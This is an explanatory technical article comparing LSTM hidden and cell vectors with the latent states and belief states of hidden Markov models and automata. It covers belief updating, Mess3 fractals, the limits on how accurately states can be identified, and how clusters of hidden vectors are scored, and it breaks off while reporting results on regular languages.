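# LSTM hidden states and the states of hidden Markov models: how they are compared and what the comparison shows

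## Hidden Markov models, LSTMs and the two meanings of "hidden state"

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a statistical model that treats a sequence of observed symbols as the output of a process that is always in one of a few unobserved states. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries vectors of real numbers from each step to the next. "Hidden state" refers to the unobserved state of the process in an HMM and to the network's vector in an LSTM. The shared name raises the question of whether an LSTM that has learned to predict sequences generated by an HMM reproduces the HMM's states in its vectors.

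The hidden states of an HMM and an LSTM are different kinds of thing. An HMM's state is part of the process that generates the data, and it changes partly at random. An LSTM's state is a vector that is called hidden only because it sits between the network's input and output. Anyone who runs the network can print it. Once training has fixed the weights, the symbols read so far completely determine the vector, so it can't contain more information about the process than they do. To keep the two distinct, the HMM's should be called a *latent state* and the LSTM's a *hidden vector*.

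### Latent states, transitions and emissions

An HMM has a finite set of latent states, a probability distribution over starting states, and two tables of probabilities. The transition table gives the probability of moving from each latent state to each possible next state, and the emission table gives the probability of each symbol in each latent state. The "Markov" assumption is that the next latent state depends only on the current one.

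Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, use an example with two latent states and three symbols. State 1 emits symbol 1 with probability 0.99 and symbol 2 with probability 0.01; state 2 emits symbol 3 with probability 0.99 and symbol 2 with probability 0.01. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.95 and switches with probability 0.05. The output alternates between runs of 1s and runs of 3s, each about twenty symbols long on average, with an occasional 2. A 1 or a 3 identifies the latent state, but a 2 doesn't help distinguish the states because both emit it equally often.

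For calculation it helps to merge the two tables. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, define one matrix T^(x) for each symbol x. The entry in row i and column j is the joint probability of emitting x and moving to state j, given that the process is in state i:

```
T^(x)_ij = Pr(x, s_j | s_i)
```

Adding these matrices over all symbols gives the ordinary transition table. The worked example is the Zero-One-Random process, which produces strings of the form 01R01R..., where each R is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The process has three latent states: from S_0 it emits 0 and moves to S_1, from S_1 it emits 1 and moves to S_R, and from S_R it emits the random symbol and returns to S_0. T^(0) therefore has two nonzero entries, a 1 from S_0 to S_1 and a ½ from S_R to S_0. T^(1) also has two, a 1 from S_1 to S_R and a ½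 from S_R to S_0.

To find the probability of a string, we write the starting distribution as a row vector, multiply it by the matrix of each symbol in turn, and add up the entries of the result. If the process is equally likely to start in each state, the vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the order S_0, S_1, S_R. Multiplying by T^(0) gives (1/6, 1/3, 0), and multiplying that by T^(1) gives (0, 0, 1/3). The string 01 therefore has probability 1/3, which matches the probability of starting in S_0, the only starting state that can produce it.

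In the example of Torre and colleagues, the states emit the symbols (a state-emitting, or Moore, HMM), while Shai and colleagues attach the symbols to the transitions between states (an edge-emitting, or Mealy, HMM). Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) note in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* that any process a finite HMM of one form can generate can also be generated by a finite HMM of the other form. To convert a state-emitting HMM to an edge-emitting one, one multiplies each state's emission probabilities by its transition probabilities. In the two-state example, T^(1) has 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 for emitting a 1 and staying in state 1, and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for emitting a 1 and leaving state 1. To convert in the other direction, one creates a new latent state for each pair of symbol just emitted and state just reached.

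That second recipe can change the number of states. For Zero-One-Random it gives four, although three are enough. Both versions produce the same strings, so the data alone can't determine how many latent states there "really" are. Asking whether a network has found *the* states of a process therefore means asking about a particular HMM. In experiments on artificial data, this is usually the one the experimenters used to generate the sequences.

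### The LSTM and its two vectors

The simplest recurrent network computes each new hidden vector from the previous vector and the current input, in one step. Such networks are hard to train over long stretches, because the training signal tends to vanish or explode on its way back through time. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in 1997 to deal with the vanishing. In the form that Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give, with the weight matrix split into its parts and the constant terms left out, the update is:

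```
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1})        input gate
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1})        forget gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1})        output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1})     candidate values
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t       cell vector
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                 output vector
```

Here x_t encodes the current symbol, usually as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that symbol's place. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W and U are the weights that training adjusts.

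The forget gate sets how much of each entry of the old cell vector is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate sets how much of the candidate value is added, which can raise or lower the entry. An entry of c therefore keeps its value for as long as its forget gate stays at 1 and its input gate at 0. Karpathy and colleagues found that trained networks come close to this, with several cells whose forget gates were almost always above 0.9. The output gate sets how much of the cell vector shows in h, and only h goes to the layer that predicts the next symbol.

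An LSTM carries two vectors, the *output vector* h and the *cell vector* c, which need not hold the same information. Suppose one entry of c is 3 after one history and −3 after another, while the output gate is shut. The corresponding entry of h is 0 both times. A researcher who looked only at h would conclude that the network had lost the difference, but c still holds it, and it can reappear in h when the gate opens. Entries of h also stay between −1 and 1, while an entry of c can grow by nearly 1 at every step, which lets the network use it to count. The pair (h, c) determines the network's future behaviour, since the gates depend on the previous h and the cell update depends on the previous c.

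Studies differ in which vector they compare with an HMM or an automaton, and the phrase "hidden state" often obscures which one they used. *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* (2018) looks for clusters in h, for an LSTM and three other recurrent designs. Karpathy and colleagues coloured text by tanh(c). Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, a tool that accepts c, h or both. They found c easier to work with, but called all of them "hidden states" for simplicity. Riechers and colleagues trained LSTMs with four stacked layers of 64 units and joined the activations of all four layers into a single vector of 256 numbers. A negative result on the top layer's h would be compatible with a positive result on that joined vector, so two papers can disagree only because they examined different vectors.

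### Automata, where the correct state is never in doubt

Much of the evidence about discrete states in recurrent networks comes from work with deterministic finite automata (DFAs), which are simpler than HMMs. A DFA has a finite set of states, an alphabet of input symbols, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that assigns exactly one next state to each pair of current state and input symbol. It reads a string from left to right and accepts the string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. For example, a DFA with two states, one for an even count of 1s so far and one for an odd count, can accept exactly the strings of 0s and 1s that have an even number of 1s.

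An LSTM has the same outward form, since its current vectors and the next symbol determine its next vectors. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) draws this parallel for recurrent networks in general, but notes that a network may have infinitely many hidden vectors. *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019) identifies continuity as the key distinction. Some of a network's vectors are closer together than others, whereas a DFA's states are only labels, so state 3 is no nearer to state 4 than to state 9. Any comparison has to account for this difference, for instance by treating vectors that lie close together as one state.

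A DFA is useful because the experimenter can run it beside the network and record the correct state after every symbol. Michalenko and colleagues did this for about 500 randomly generated languages, whose DFAs had up to 14 states. They trained a recurrent network on strings inside and outside each language and recorded its hidden vector next to the DFA's state at every step. Infinitely many DFAs accept the same language, so they used the smallest one, which is unique. This gives "the correct state" a definite meaning, which is harder to do for an HMM.

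Even a perfect observer of an HMM may be unsure which state it is in. Someone who starts watching the Zero-One-Random process at a random moment and sees a single 0 can work out from the vector (1/6, 1/3, 0) that S_1 is now twice as likely as S_0, but can't tell which of the two is the current state. A network that predicts such data well might store the most likely latent state or the probabilities themselves (the *belief state*). Experiments with a DFA can't distinguish these two possibilities, because a reader who knows the machine and its starting state always puts all the probability on one state. Michalenko and colleagues also trained their networks to decide whether a string belongs to a language, not to predict its next symbol. Results on automata are good evidence that recurrent networks can organise their vectors around discrete states, but much weaker evidence about what they do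 when the state is uncertain.

### Why anyone compares them

The practical reason to compare the two is that people can interpret an HMM but mostly can't interpret an LSTM. A person can go through an HMM state by state, see which symbols each state tends to emit and which states tend to follow it, and give it a name. The LSTM usually predicts better, sometimes even when it is very small. *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, 2016) reports an average log-likelihood per character on the text of Shakespeare of −2.41 for an LSTM with 5 dimensions and −2.50 for an HMM with 20 states (closer to zero is better). If the LSTM's vectors behaved like an HMM's states, one might have both the better predictions and a readable account of them.

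*Comparative Analysis of the Hidden Markov Model and LSTM*, a 2020 simulation study, found that an HMM trained with labelled states beat an LSTM when samples were few, even on data designed to violate the Markov assumption. Neuroscientists have a different reason for comparing HMMs with recurrent networks. HMMs divide animal behaviour into discrete modes with random switches between them, while recurrent networks model the continuous activity of neural populations. Torre and colleagues wanted to know how such continuous activity could produce discrete, randomly switching behaviour.

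Early attempts to interpret LSTMs did not compare them with a reference model. Karpathy and colleagues trained character-level networks on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel, then examined individual cells. One cell's activation started high at the beginning of each line and decayed towards the end. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an if-statement. A quotation cell stayed reliable over about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100. Strobelt and colleagues' LSTMVis tool made this kind of search interactive. A user marks a phrase, sees which entries of the hidden-state vector stay above a threshold throughout it, and retrieves other passages with a similar pattern.

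The quotation cell resembles a machine with two states, inside and outside quotation marks, while the line-length cell tracks a quantity that has no obvious division into states. Reading cells by eye explains only the legible ones, which make up about a tenth of the dimensions in Krakovna and Doshi-Velez's summary of that work. A novel also comes with no true list of latent states to check the whole network against, but artificial data generated from a known HMM or DFA does.

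### Three questions

Whether an LSTM learns an HMM's states is really three questions. The first is whether the LSTM's hidden vectors form groups. The second is whether those groups, or directions in the space of vectors, correspond to the HMM's latent states. The third is whether the network uses those groups or directions in its computation. Evidence on one question does not settle the others.

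An LSTM's hidden-state vectors can form clusters that don't correspond to latent states. Every gate receives the current symbol directly, so the vectors may form one cluster after a 0 and another after a 1. On Zero-One-Random data, neither cluster would be a latent state. The vectors can also carry information about latent states without forming clusters. If a network stores the probability of being in state 1 as a position along some direction, the vectors may be spread out with no gaps, and a simple model trained afterwards to read that probability (a *probe*) could still recover it accurately.

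The network may not use the information that a probe finds in its hidden state. A probe can read any direction in the vector, including one that the network's output layer and recurrent weights map to zero, and information along that direction doesn't affect any prediction. To show that the network relies on the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

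The study by Torre and colleagues shows that different tests for HMM-like states can give different answers in the same networks. These were simple recurrent networks, not LSTMs, and they generated sequences from random input noise instead of predicting symbols they had read. Their activity formed groups, lingering in distinct slow regions, but these regions matched the kinds of output and did not correspond one for one to the latent states. When the team lengthened a chain-shaped HMM from two latent states towards five, no further regions appeared along the orbit. Without the noise, all activity settled to a single point, so the regions were not the separate resting points one might expect of discrete states. The team found that a small set of neurons moved the network from region to region and confirmed this by intervening on them, whereas a cluster plot alone would have revealed the regions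 but not this mechanism.

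## What a perfect predictor of HMM data has to store

Someone who knows an HMM exactly but sees only its symbols makes the best possible predictions by computing the belief state and predicting from it. An LSTM that predicted HMM data perfectly would also see only the symbols, so its hidden vector should be compared with the belief state as well as the latent state.

### Updating the belief

Write the belief as a row vector η, whose entry η_i is the probability of latent state i. Now a new symbol x arrives. The probability that the process emits x and moves to state j is the sum over i of η_i T^(x)_ij, which is entry j of the vector ηT^(x). The Markov assumption justifies this step: given the current latent state, earlier symbols make no difference to what follows. Adding up the entries gives the probability of x itself, ηT^(x)1, where 1 is a column of ones. Dividing the one by the other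 gives the new belief:

```
η' = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1)
```

An observer can compute the new belief from the old belief and the new symbol, and can therefore forget the earlier symbols. An LSTM's update has the same form, with its vectors in place of η. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, call these beliefs *mixed states* and trace them to work by David Blackwell in the 1950s.

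Take an HMM with two latent states, A and B. At each step the process stays where it is with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, then emits a symbol from the state it has reached. That symbol is a 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and otherwise a 0. The matrices, with A first, are:

```
T^(1) = | 0.72  0.02 |      T^(0) = | 0.18  0.08 |
        | 0.08  0.18 |              | 0.02  0.72 |
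```

The entry 0.72 is 0.9 × 0.8, for staying in A and emitting a 1. If the observer starts at (0.5, 0.5) and sees a 1, multiplying by T^(1) gives (0.40, 0.10), and dividing by the total of 0.50 gives (0.80, 0.20). Continuing with 1, 1 and 0 gives:

| Symbol | Probability of A before seeing it | Probability of the symbol | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
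| 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

The second column allows for a switch since the last symbol, so 0.80 drops to 0.74 before the second 1 raises it again. The final 0 is four times as likely in B as in A, but the odds were already about six to one in favour of A, so A remains the better guess.

The example has only two latent states but has already produced four different beliefs. Each further 1 would raise the belief in A towards a limit of about 0.96 that it never reaches, so the number of possible beliefs is infinite. A network that stored only "A" or "B" would treat beliefs in A of 0.95 and 0.61 alike, although the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.72 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

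### When the beliefs are finite in number

Some HMMs need only a few beliefs. An HMM is *unifilar* if the current latent state and the emitted symbol together determine the next latent state, which means that each row of each matrix T^(x) has at most one nonzero entry. An observer who knows the starting state of a unifilar HMM can track its state exactly from the emitted symbols, as with a DFA, so there are no more beliefs than latent states. The two-state example isn't unifilar, because from A it can emit a 1 and either stay in A or move to B.

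The Zero-One-Random process is unifilar, and an observer who starts with no idea of the state soon finds it. From (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), in the order S_0, S_1, S_R, the update gives:

- After 0 the belief is (1/3, 2/3, 0), and after 1 it is (1/3, 0, 2/3).
- After 00 the state is certainly S_1, after 01 it is S_R, and after 11 it is S_0.
- After 10 the belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and either next symbol then settles the matter.

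The observer can hold seven beliefs: four uncertain ones, which occur only at the start, and one certain belief for each of the three latent states. The observer is certain of the latent state after two symbols two-thirds of the time, and always after three. From then on, storing the belief is equivalent to storing the latent state, so for this process the two differ only in the first few steps.

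An observer can take longer to identify the state of a larger unifilar HMM. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2023), in *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning Reveal When Next-Generation Reservoir Computer Predictions Succeed*, note that there are typically infinitely many uncertain beliefs when the starting state is unknown. The observer eventually finds the state with probability 1, but no fixed number of symbols guarantees it.

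In a nonunifilar HMM, the outputs may only ever identify the current state temporarily. Jurgens and Crutchfield's simplest case, the Simple Nonunifilar Source, has two states, C and D. From C the process always emits a 0, then stays or moves to D with equal probability. From D it either emits a 0 and stays or emits a 1 and returns to C, also with equal probability. A 1 therefore means that the process is now in C. After that, the probability that it is in C falls to 1/2 after one 0, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three. A perfect predictor of this two-state process has to count the 0s since the last 1, with no upper limit on the count.

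### Mess3 and its fractal of beliefs

In most non-unifilar HMMs, no symbol resets the belief, and the reachable beliefs form a more complicated set. The usual test case is Mess3, which has three latent states and three symbols, a, b and c. Each latent state has a most likely symbol. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains that the parameter α controls how clearly the symbols indicate the state, and x controls how readily the state changes. The process stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x and moves to each of the other two with probability x. The resulting state emits its most likely symbol with probability α and each of the others with probability (1 − α)/2.

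Riechers and colleagues used x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, which makes Mess3 similar to the A and B example but with three states. After a first symbol a, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the second symbol is also a, the first entry rises to 0.97, whereas if it is b, the belief becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

A belief over three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. Each of the three symbols maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself, nearer to the corner of the state that favours that symbol. Repeating these maps endlessly produces smaller and smaller copies, and the result is a fractal, a set whose parts resemble the whole. Points in the same small copy come from sequences that end in the same few symbols.

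The shape depends strongly on the parameters. Jurgens and Crutchfield fixed α at 0.6 and varied x from 0 to 0.5. At small x the beliefs nearly filled the triangle, with most of the probability near its corners. They shrank to three points at x = 1/3 and spread into a fractal again at larger x. At x = 1/3 the process is equally likely to move to any state, so only the latest symbol is informative. After an a, for instance, the belief is always (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Mess3 isn't unifilar even at this setting, so a non-unifilar HMM can also have finitely many beliefs.

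The average uncertainty about the next symbol varied smoothly with x despite these changes of shape. We can therefore infer little about the belief geometry a network would need from how well it predicts.

### Why a perfect recurrent network must carry the belief

An LSTM in these experiments learns only to predict the next symbol, but to do this perfectly at every step it may have to distinguish beliefs that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. On Zero-One-Random data, an observer is certain of S_R after 01 and divided equally between S_0 and S_1 after 10. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases. If it is a 0, the process is in S_0 after 010 and will emit another 0, while after 100 it is in S_1 and will emit a 1. A network with the same hidden vector after 01 and 10 would also have the same vector after reading that 0, so at least one of its next predictions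 would be wrong.

The general argument takes only a few lines. Let v_t be everything the network carries forward from step t, which for an LSTM means h and c in every layer. The next vector is a fixed function of v_t and the next symbol, and the network's output is a distribution q(x | v_t). Suppose that this output is exactly right after every possible past. The probability of any continuation is then a product of outputs:

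```
Pr(x_{t+1} ... x_{t+n} | past) = q(x_{t+1} | v_t) · q(x_{t+2} | v_{t+1}) · ... · q(x_{t+n} | v_{t+n−1})
```

The vector v_t and the symbols of the continuation determine every later vector in the product, so the past affects the right-hand side only through v_t. Two pasts that lead to the same vector therefore give the same distribution over all futures.

Equal beliefs always give equal futures, but Riechers and colleagues point out that the converse can fail if the model has redundant parts. Call an HMM minimal if different beliefs always give different futures. For a minimal HMM, two pasts with the same vector must have the same belief, so some function maps each vector to its belief.

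The A and B example meets the condition, since the probability of a 1 at the next step is 0.26 plus 0.48 times the belief in A. The belief is therefore a linear function of the network's correct output, so finding it in the hidden vector wouldn't show that the network stores anything beyond its next prediction. The same is true of Mess3 at the settings Riechers and colleagues used. Zero-One-Random is a stronger test because some of its beliefs give the same probabilities for the next step and differ only in the probabilities they give for later steps.

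Shai and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why recurrent networks should represent beliefs. The reasoning rests on Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (2001), which groups two pasts into the same *causal state* whenever they give the same distribution over all futures. The paper proves that any other grouping that predicts equally well can only subdivide the causal states, apart from pasts of probability zero. The causal states are the latent states in a minimal unifilar HMM, but in the A and B example they are the infinitely many beliefs.

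Because the theorem allows subdivision, it doesn't limit what else a network may store. A vector that encoded the entire past, say as the digits of a very long number, would also support perfect prediction. Even an untrained network could satisfy the theorem's conclusion. If its random weights gave every past a different vector, some function from vectors to beliefs would exist, though it might be complicated. The existence of such a function is therefore not evidence of learning. Researchers have to show that the function is simple, and simpler than it would be for an untrained network.

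The proof doesn't show that the function is linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer (a network without recurrence) with hand-chosen weights. It perfectly predicts a process in which every third symbol depends on the two random symbols before it, but it doesn't represent the beliefs linearly. The proof also doesn't show that the vectors form clusters. Two pasts that lead to the same belief may have vectors that are far apart, and on Mess3 data the beliefs themselves don't fall into a few tight groups.

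A given type of network may be unable to predict perfectly. Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, proved that simple recurrent networks can express only some of the distributions that finite-state models can. A nearly perfect predictor needs only finitely many memories. If an observer divides the space of beliefs into small boxes and remembers only the current box, the error in the uncertainty about the next symbol goes to zero as the boxes shrink, by a bound that Jurgens and Crutchfield cite. An LSTM with a few dozen distinct clusters could therefore predict Mess3 well without reproducing its fractal.

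### The accuracy ceiling

The belief also limits how accurately anyone can identify the current latent state from past symbols. The best guess is the state with the highest probability, and that probability is the chance that the guess is correct. The same limit applies to a probe on an LSTM's vectors, since those vectors depend only on the past symbols.

In the A and B example, the best guess after one symbol is right 80% of the time. A second symbol doesn't improve this, because the best guess is still the state that favours the latest symbol. The belief in A is 0.58 after 01 and 0.42 after 10. With three symbols, the first two can outweigh the last. After 110 the belief in A is 0.56, so A is the better guess even though the last symbol favours B. This string and 001, the same string with the symbols swapped, make up about 19% of cases. Using all three symbols raises accuracy in those cases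 from 44% to 56%, and overall accuracy to about 82%. Longer pasts add little, and accuracy levels off at about 83%.

After three symbols, a probe can identify the state correctly at most 82% of the time. A score of 80% would show only that the vector retains the latest symbol. Because the two figures are so close, this process is a weak test of memory. On Zero-One-Random data, by contrast, the maximum is 100% from the third symbol on.

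Even a predictor that knows the latent state can't always guess the next symbol. In the A and B example, it would be correct 74% of the time. An observer who has seen a long run of past symbols reaches about 66%, and one who remembers only the latest symbol reaches 64%. An LSTM with just two distinct vectors, one for each latest symbol, would therefore lose less than two percentage points of accuracy by ignoring earlier symbols. Training on such data thus puts little pressure on a network to represent the full belief.

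The gap between 74% and 66% also shows why researchers can't read the optimum for a non-unifilar HMM directly from its probability tables. Jurgens and Crutchfield's *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) makes the same point about the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per symbol given the whole past. A simple formula gives the entropy rate for a unifilar HMM but can be badly wrong for other HMMs. For those, one has to follow the beliefs over a long sequence and average.

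### Different HMMs that generate the same sequences

Different HMMs can generate the same sequences, as the three-state and four-state versions of Zero-One-Random show. The simplest case is relabelling, since exchanging the names A and B along with their probabilities doesn't change the data. An analysis can therefore match a network's groups to latent states only up to a choice of names.

Two HMMs of the same size can also generate the same sequences without being relabelled copies of each other. For example, a version of the Simple Nonunifilar Source could leave C with probability 2/3 at each step and D with probability 1/2. The gap between one 1 and the next depends on the total time spent in C and D. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the distribution of that total, so the swapped HMM generates the same sequences. Jurgens and Crutchfield obtained such a pair from a three-state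 HMM that also generates the same sequences.

The two versions imply different beliefs after the same symbols. After a 1 and then a 0, the belief in D is 2/3 under the first version and 1/2 under the second. A researcher who labelled each step with its most likely latent state would choose D under the first version but find a tie under the second. Yet both versions give a probability of 1/3 that the next symbol is a 1, and the belief in D under the second is always three-quarters of the belief under the first. Riechers and colleagues state that, in general, the belief geometry of minimal models is unique up to a linear transformation. The beliefs are therefore a better-defined target than the most likely states, at least for an analysis that allows a linear map.

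If a model isn't minimal, its set of beliefs can greatly overstate what a perfect predictor has to store. Jurgens and Crutchfield's "Cantor machine" has two latent states and an uncountable set of beliefs, arranged as the fractal left when one removes the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. But both latent states give the next symbol the same probabilities, so the output is a series of biased coin tosses and a perfect predictor needs no memory. An LSTM trained on this data could fail to represent the fractal without predicting any worse.

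Unifilar HMMs largely avoid the problem. Each process that a finite unifilar HMM can generate has exactly one smallest unifilar HMM, apart from the names of its states. "The correct states" are therefore as well defined as the states of the smallest DFA for a language.

### How close LSTMs come to the optimum

Unifilar HMMs also have an optimum that is easy to calculate. Once an observer has found the latent state s, the best guess is the symbol which that state emits most often. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

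```
P_min = Σ_s Pr(s) · [1 − max_x Pr(x | s)]
```

Marzen and Crutchfield (2019), in *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, compared LSTMs with this optimum on minimal unifilar HMMs. The HMMs covered the possible two-symbol layouts with up to four states, more than a thousand in all, with random emission probabilities. For each HMM, they generated 5,000 symbols, trained on the first half and tested on the second. They also tried logistic regression, with the last few symbols as input, and reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks that keep their random recurrent weights and train only the output layer.

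The LSTMs' accuracy fell short of the optimum by 3.9% on average, against 4.0% for reservoir computers and 6.5% for logistic regression. When Marzen and Crutchfield chose the best network size for each HMM, the worst shortfalls were 4.6% for LSTMs, 9.7% for reservoir computers and 27.3% for logistic regression. Some networks of other sizes fell short by as much as 50%.

The shortfall has little to do with what an LSTM can represent. One of the HMMs generates the Even Process, in which the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. To predict it, a network only has to track whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. The rule h_{t+1} = x_t(1 − h_t) does this with a single number, h, which a 0 resets to 0 and a 1 flips between 0 and 1. Marzen and Crutchfield note that an LSTM with one unit can implement this rule, yet their trained LSTMs, with up to 121 units, fell slightly short.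 In earlier work, a statistical method that infers the HMM directly had found the correct one almost every time from far less data.

But 2,500 symbols is very little training data for a neural network, and a test of the same length has a sampling error of about one percentage point. The average of 3.9% is better read as a result about small samples than as a limit on LSTMs.

The later study by Marzen and colleagues used much larger machines: 100 random unifilar HMMs, each generated from 300 candidate states, of which about 80% typically remained in use. The lowest possible error rate on such processes is close to 25%. LSTMs with 110 units did better than the reservoir computers but still made roughly 50% more errors than the minimum. This puts their error rate near 37%, about halfway between the minimum and the 50% expected from random guessing. Marzen and colleagues fixed the number of units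 to make the comparison between methods fair, so the result doesn't show what a larger LSTM could do. Because these LSTMs were far from optimal, the proof that a hidden vector must determine the belief doesn't apply to them.

Riechers and colleagues trained their LSTMs under much more favourable conditions. They used regression to recover beliefs about Mess3's three latent states from the LSTMs' vectors. These LSTMs trained for 20,000 epochs, each with 200 batches of 128 sequences of eight symbols. That is about four billion symbols, more than a million times as many as each of Marzen and Crutchfield's networks received.

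## Clustering the hidden vectors and comparing clusters with known states

Clustering is a direct way to test whether a network's hidden vectors form groups that match the states of a known model. A clustering algorithm groups vectors by how close they are to each other, without information about the states. If most of the groups contain vectors from only one state, the network separates the model's states, at least roughly.

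In the 1990s, researchers clustered the hidden vectors of simpler recurrent networks and turned the clusters into DFAs. John Kolen objected in 1993 that dividing a continuous space into cells discards information. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues revisited the dispute in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), using modern networks, including LSTMs. They use the term "clustering hypothesis" for the assumption that vectors with the same meaning lie close together.

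### Pairing each vector with a true state

The researcher first runs a DFA alongside the network and stores each hidden vector with the DFA's current state, as in the study by Michalenko and colleagues. After doing this for a few thousand strings, the researcher gives the vectors, without the states, to a clustering algorithm. The researcher then counts how many vectors from each state fell into each cluster and turns the counts into a score.

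For LSTMs, Muškardin and colleagues joined the output vector h and the cell vector c into one vector and measured the straight-line distance between the combined vectors. This choice affects the result because entries of c can grow much larger than those of h and dominate the distance.

### What each clustering algorithm assumes

*K-means* requires the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the mean of its vectors. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The boundary between two neighbouring clusters is flat and lies halfway between their centres, so k-means suits compact clusters of similar width. If the vectors of one state form a long thin strip, k-means may split the strip into pieces or assign one end of it to a neighbouring cluster. It also returns k clusters even if the data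 has no gaps.

*DBSCAN* finds dense regions. The user sets a radius, ε, and a minimum number of neighbours. A vector with enough neighbours within the radius belongs to a dense region, and DBSCAN joins regions that touch, so a cluster can have any shape. It leaves isolated vectors unassigned. The method assumes that ε is smaller than the gaps between states and larger than the gaps within them, everywhere in the space. OPTICS, a variant, depends less on the choice of ε.

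*Mean shift* treats each cluster as a peak in the density of vectors. Starting from each vector, it repeatedly moves a window of fixed width, the bandwidth, to the mean of the vectors inside it until the window settles on a peak. Vectors that lead to the same peak form a cluster. A wide window merges all the vectors into one cluster, and a very narrow one finds a peak at almost every vector.

Only k-means asks for the number of clusters outright, but the radius and the bandwidth largely determine it too.

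### Scoring the clusters

Muškardin and colleagues score a clustering by its *ambiguity*, which is the entropy (average uncertainty) of the true state within a cluster. Let p(q|k) be the share of vectors in cluster k whose true state is q, n_k the number of vectors in that cluster, N the number of vectors overall and |Q| the number of states:

```
amb(k) = − Σ_q p(q|k) · log_|Q| p(q|k)
wamb   = Σ_k (n_k / N) · amb(k)
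```

The logarithm is to base |Q|, so the score ranges from 0, when every cluster holds a single state, to 1, when every cluster is an even mixture of all states. The second line is the *weighted ambiguity*, which gives large clusters more weight.

Suppose there are two states and two clusters of 100 vectors each. The first cluster contains 90 vectors from state A and 10 from state B, and the second contains 20 from A and 80 from B. The ambiguity of the first is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47, and the ambiguity of the second is −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.72. The clusters are the same size, so the weighted ambiguity is their average, about 0.60. Labeling each cluster with its most common state would still be right for 170 of the 200 vectors, or 85%. Ambiguity gives a higher number than an error rate does, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the clusters are wrong 60% of the time.

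Two other scores are common in work on clustering. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing a vector's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its state. The normalized version (NMI) divides this by the average of the cluster and state entropies. The *Rand index* is the fraction of vector pairs for which the clustering and the true states agree on whether the two vectors belong together. The adjusted version (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so that random groupings score about 0. NMI and ARI both reach 1 when the clusters match the states exactly.

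The scores differ most in how they treat extra clusters. The table gives all three scores for the example above and for three clusterings of 200 vectors, 100 from each state, in which every cluster is pure.

| Clustering | Weighted ambiguity | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, split 90/10 and 20/80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Two pure clusters of 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty pure clusters of 10 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
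| 200 clusters of one vector | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |

The twenty pure clusters score lower than the two mixed ones on both NMI and ARI. Muškardin and colleagues chose ambiguity over NMI because they consider a pure clustering with a few extra clusters more useful for analysing a network than a small, mixed one. Unlike a one-to-one matching of clusters with states, ambiguity doesn't penalise a state for having several clusters. But splitting a cluster can never raise the weighted ambiguity. An algorithm that gives every vector its own cluster gets zero, the best possible score, so the number of clusters has to be reported with the score.

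### Results on regular languages

Muškardin and colleagues used 59 regular languages, the kind that DFAs can recognise. They took five from earlier work and generated the rest from 30 random DFAs and 24 random Moore machines, which give each state one of several outputs instead of just accept or reject. The machines had up to 12 states. On each language they trained simple recurrent networks (one version with tanh activation and one with ReLU), LSTMs, and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which resemble LSTMs but have two gates and no separate cell vector. They trained each of these four types at three sizes, twice per size, which made 1,416 networks in total. They analysed the 1,350 that classified at least 80% of new strings correctly.

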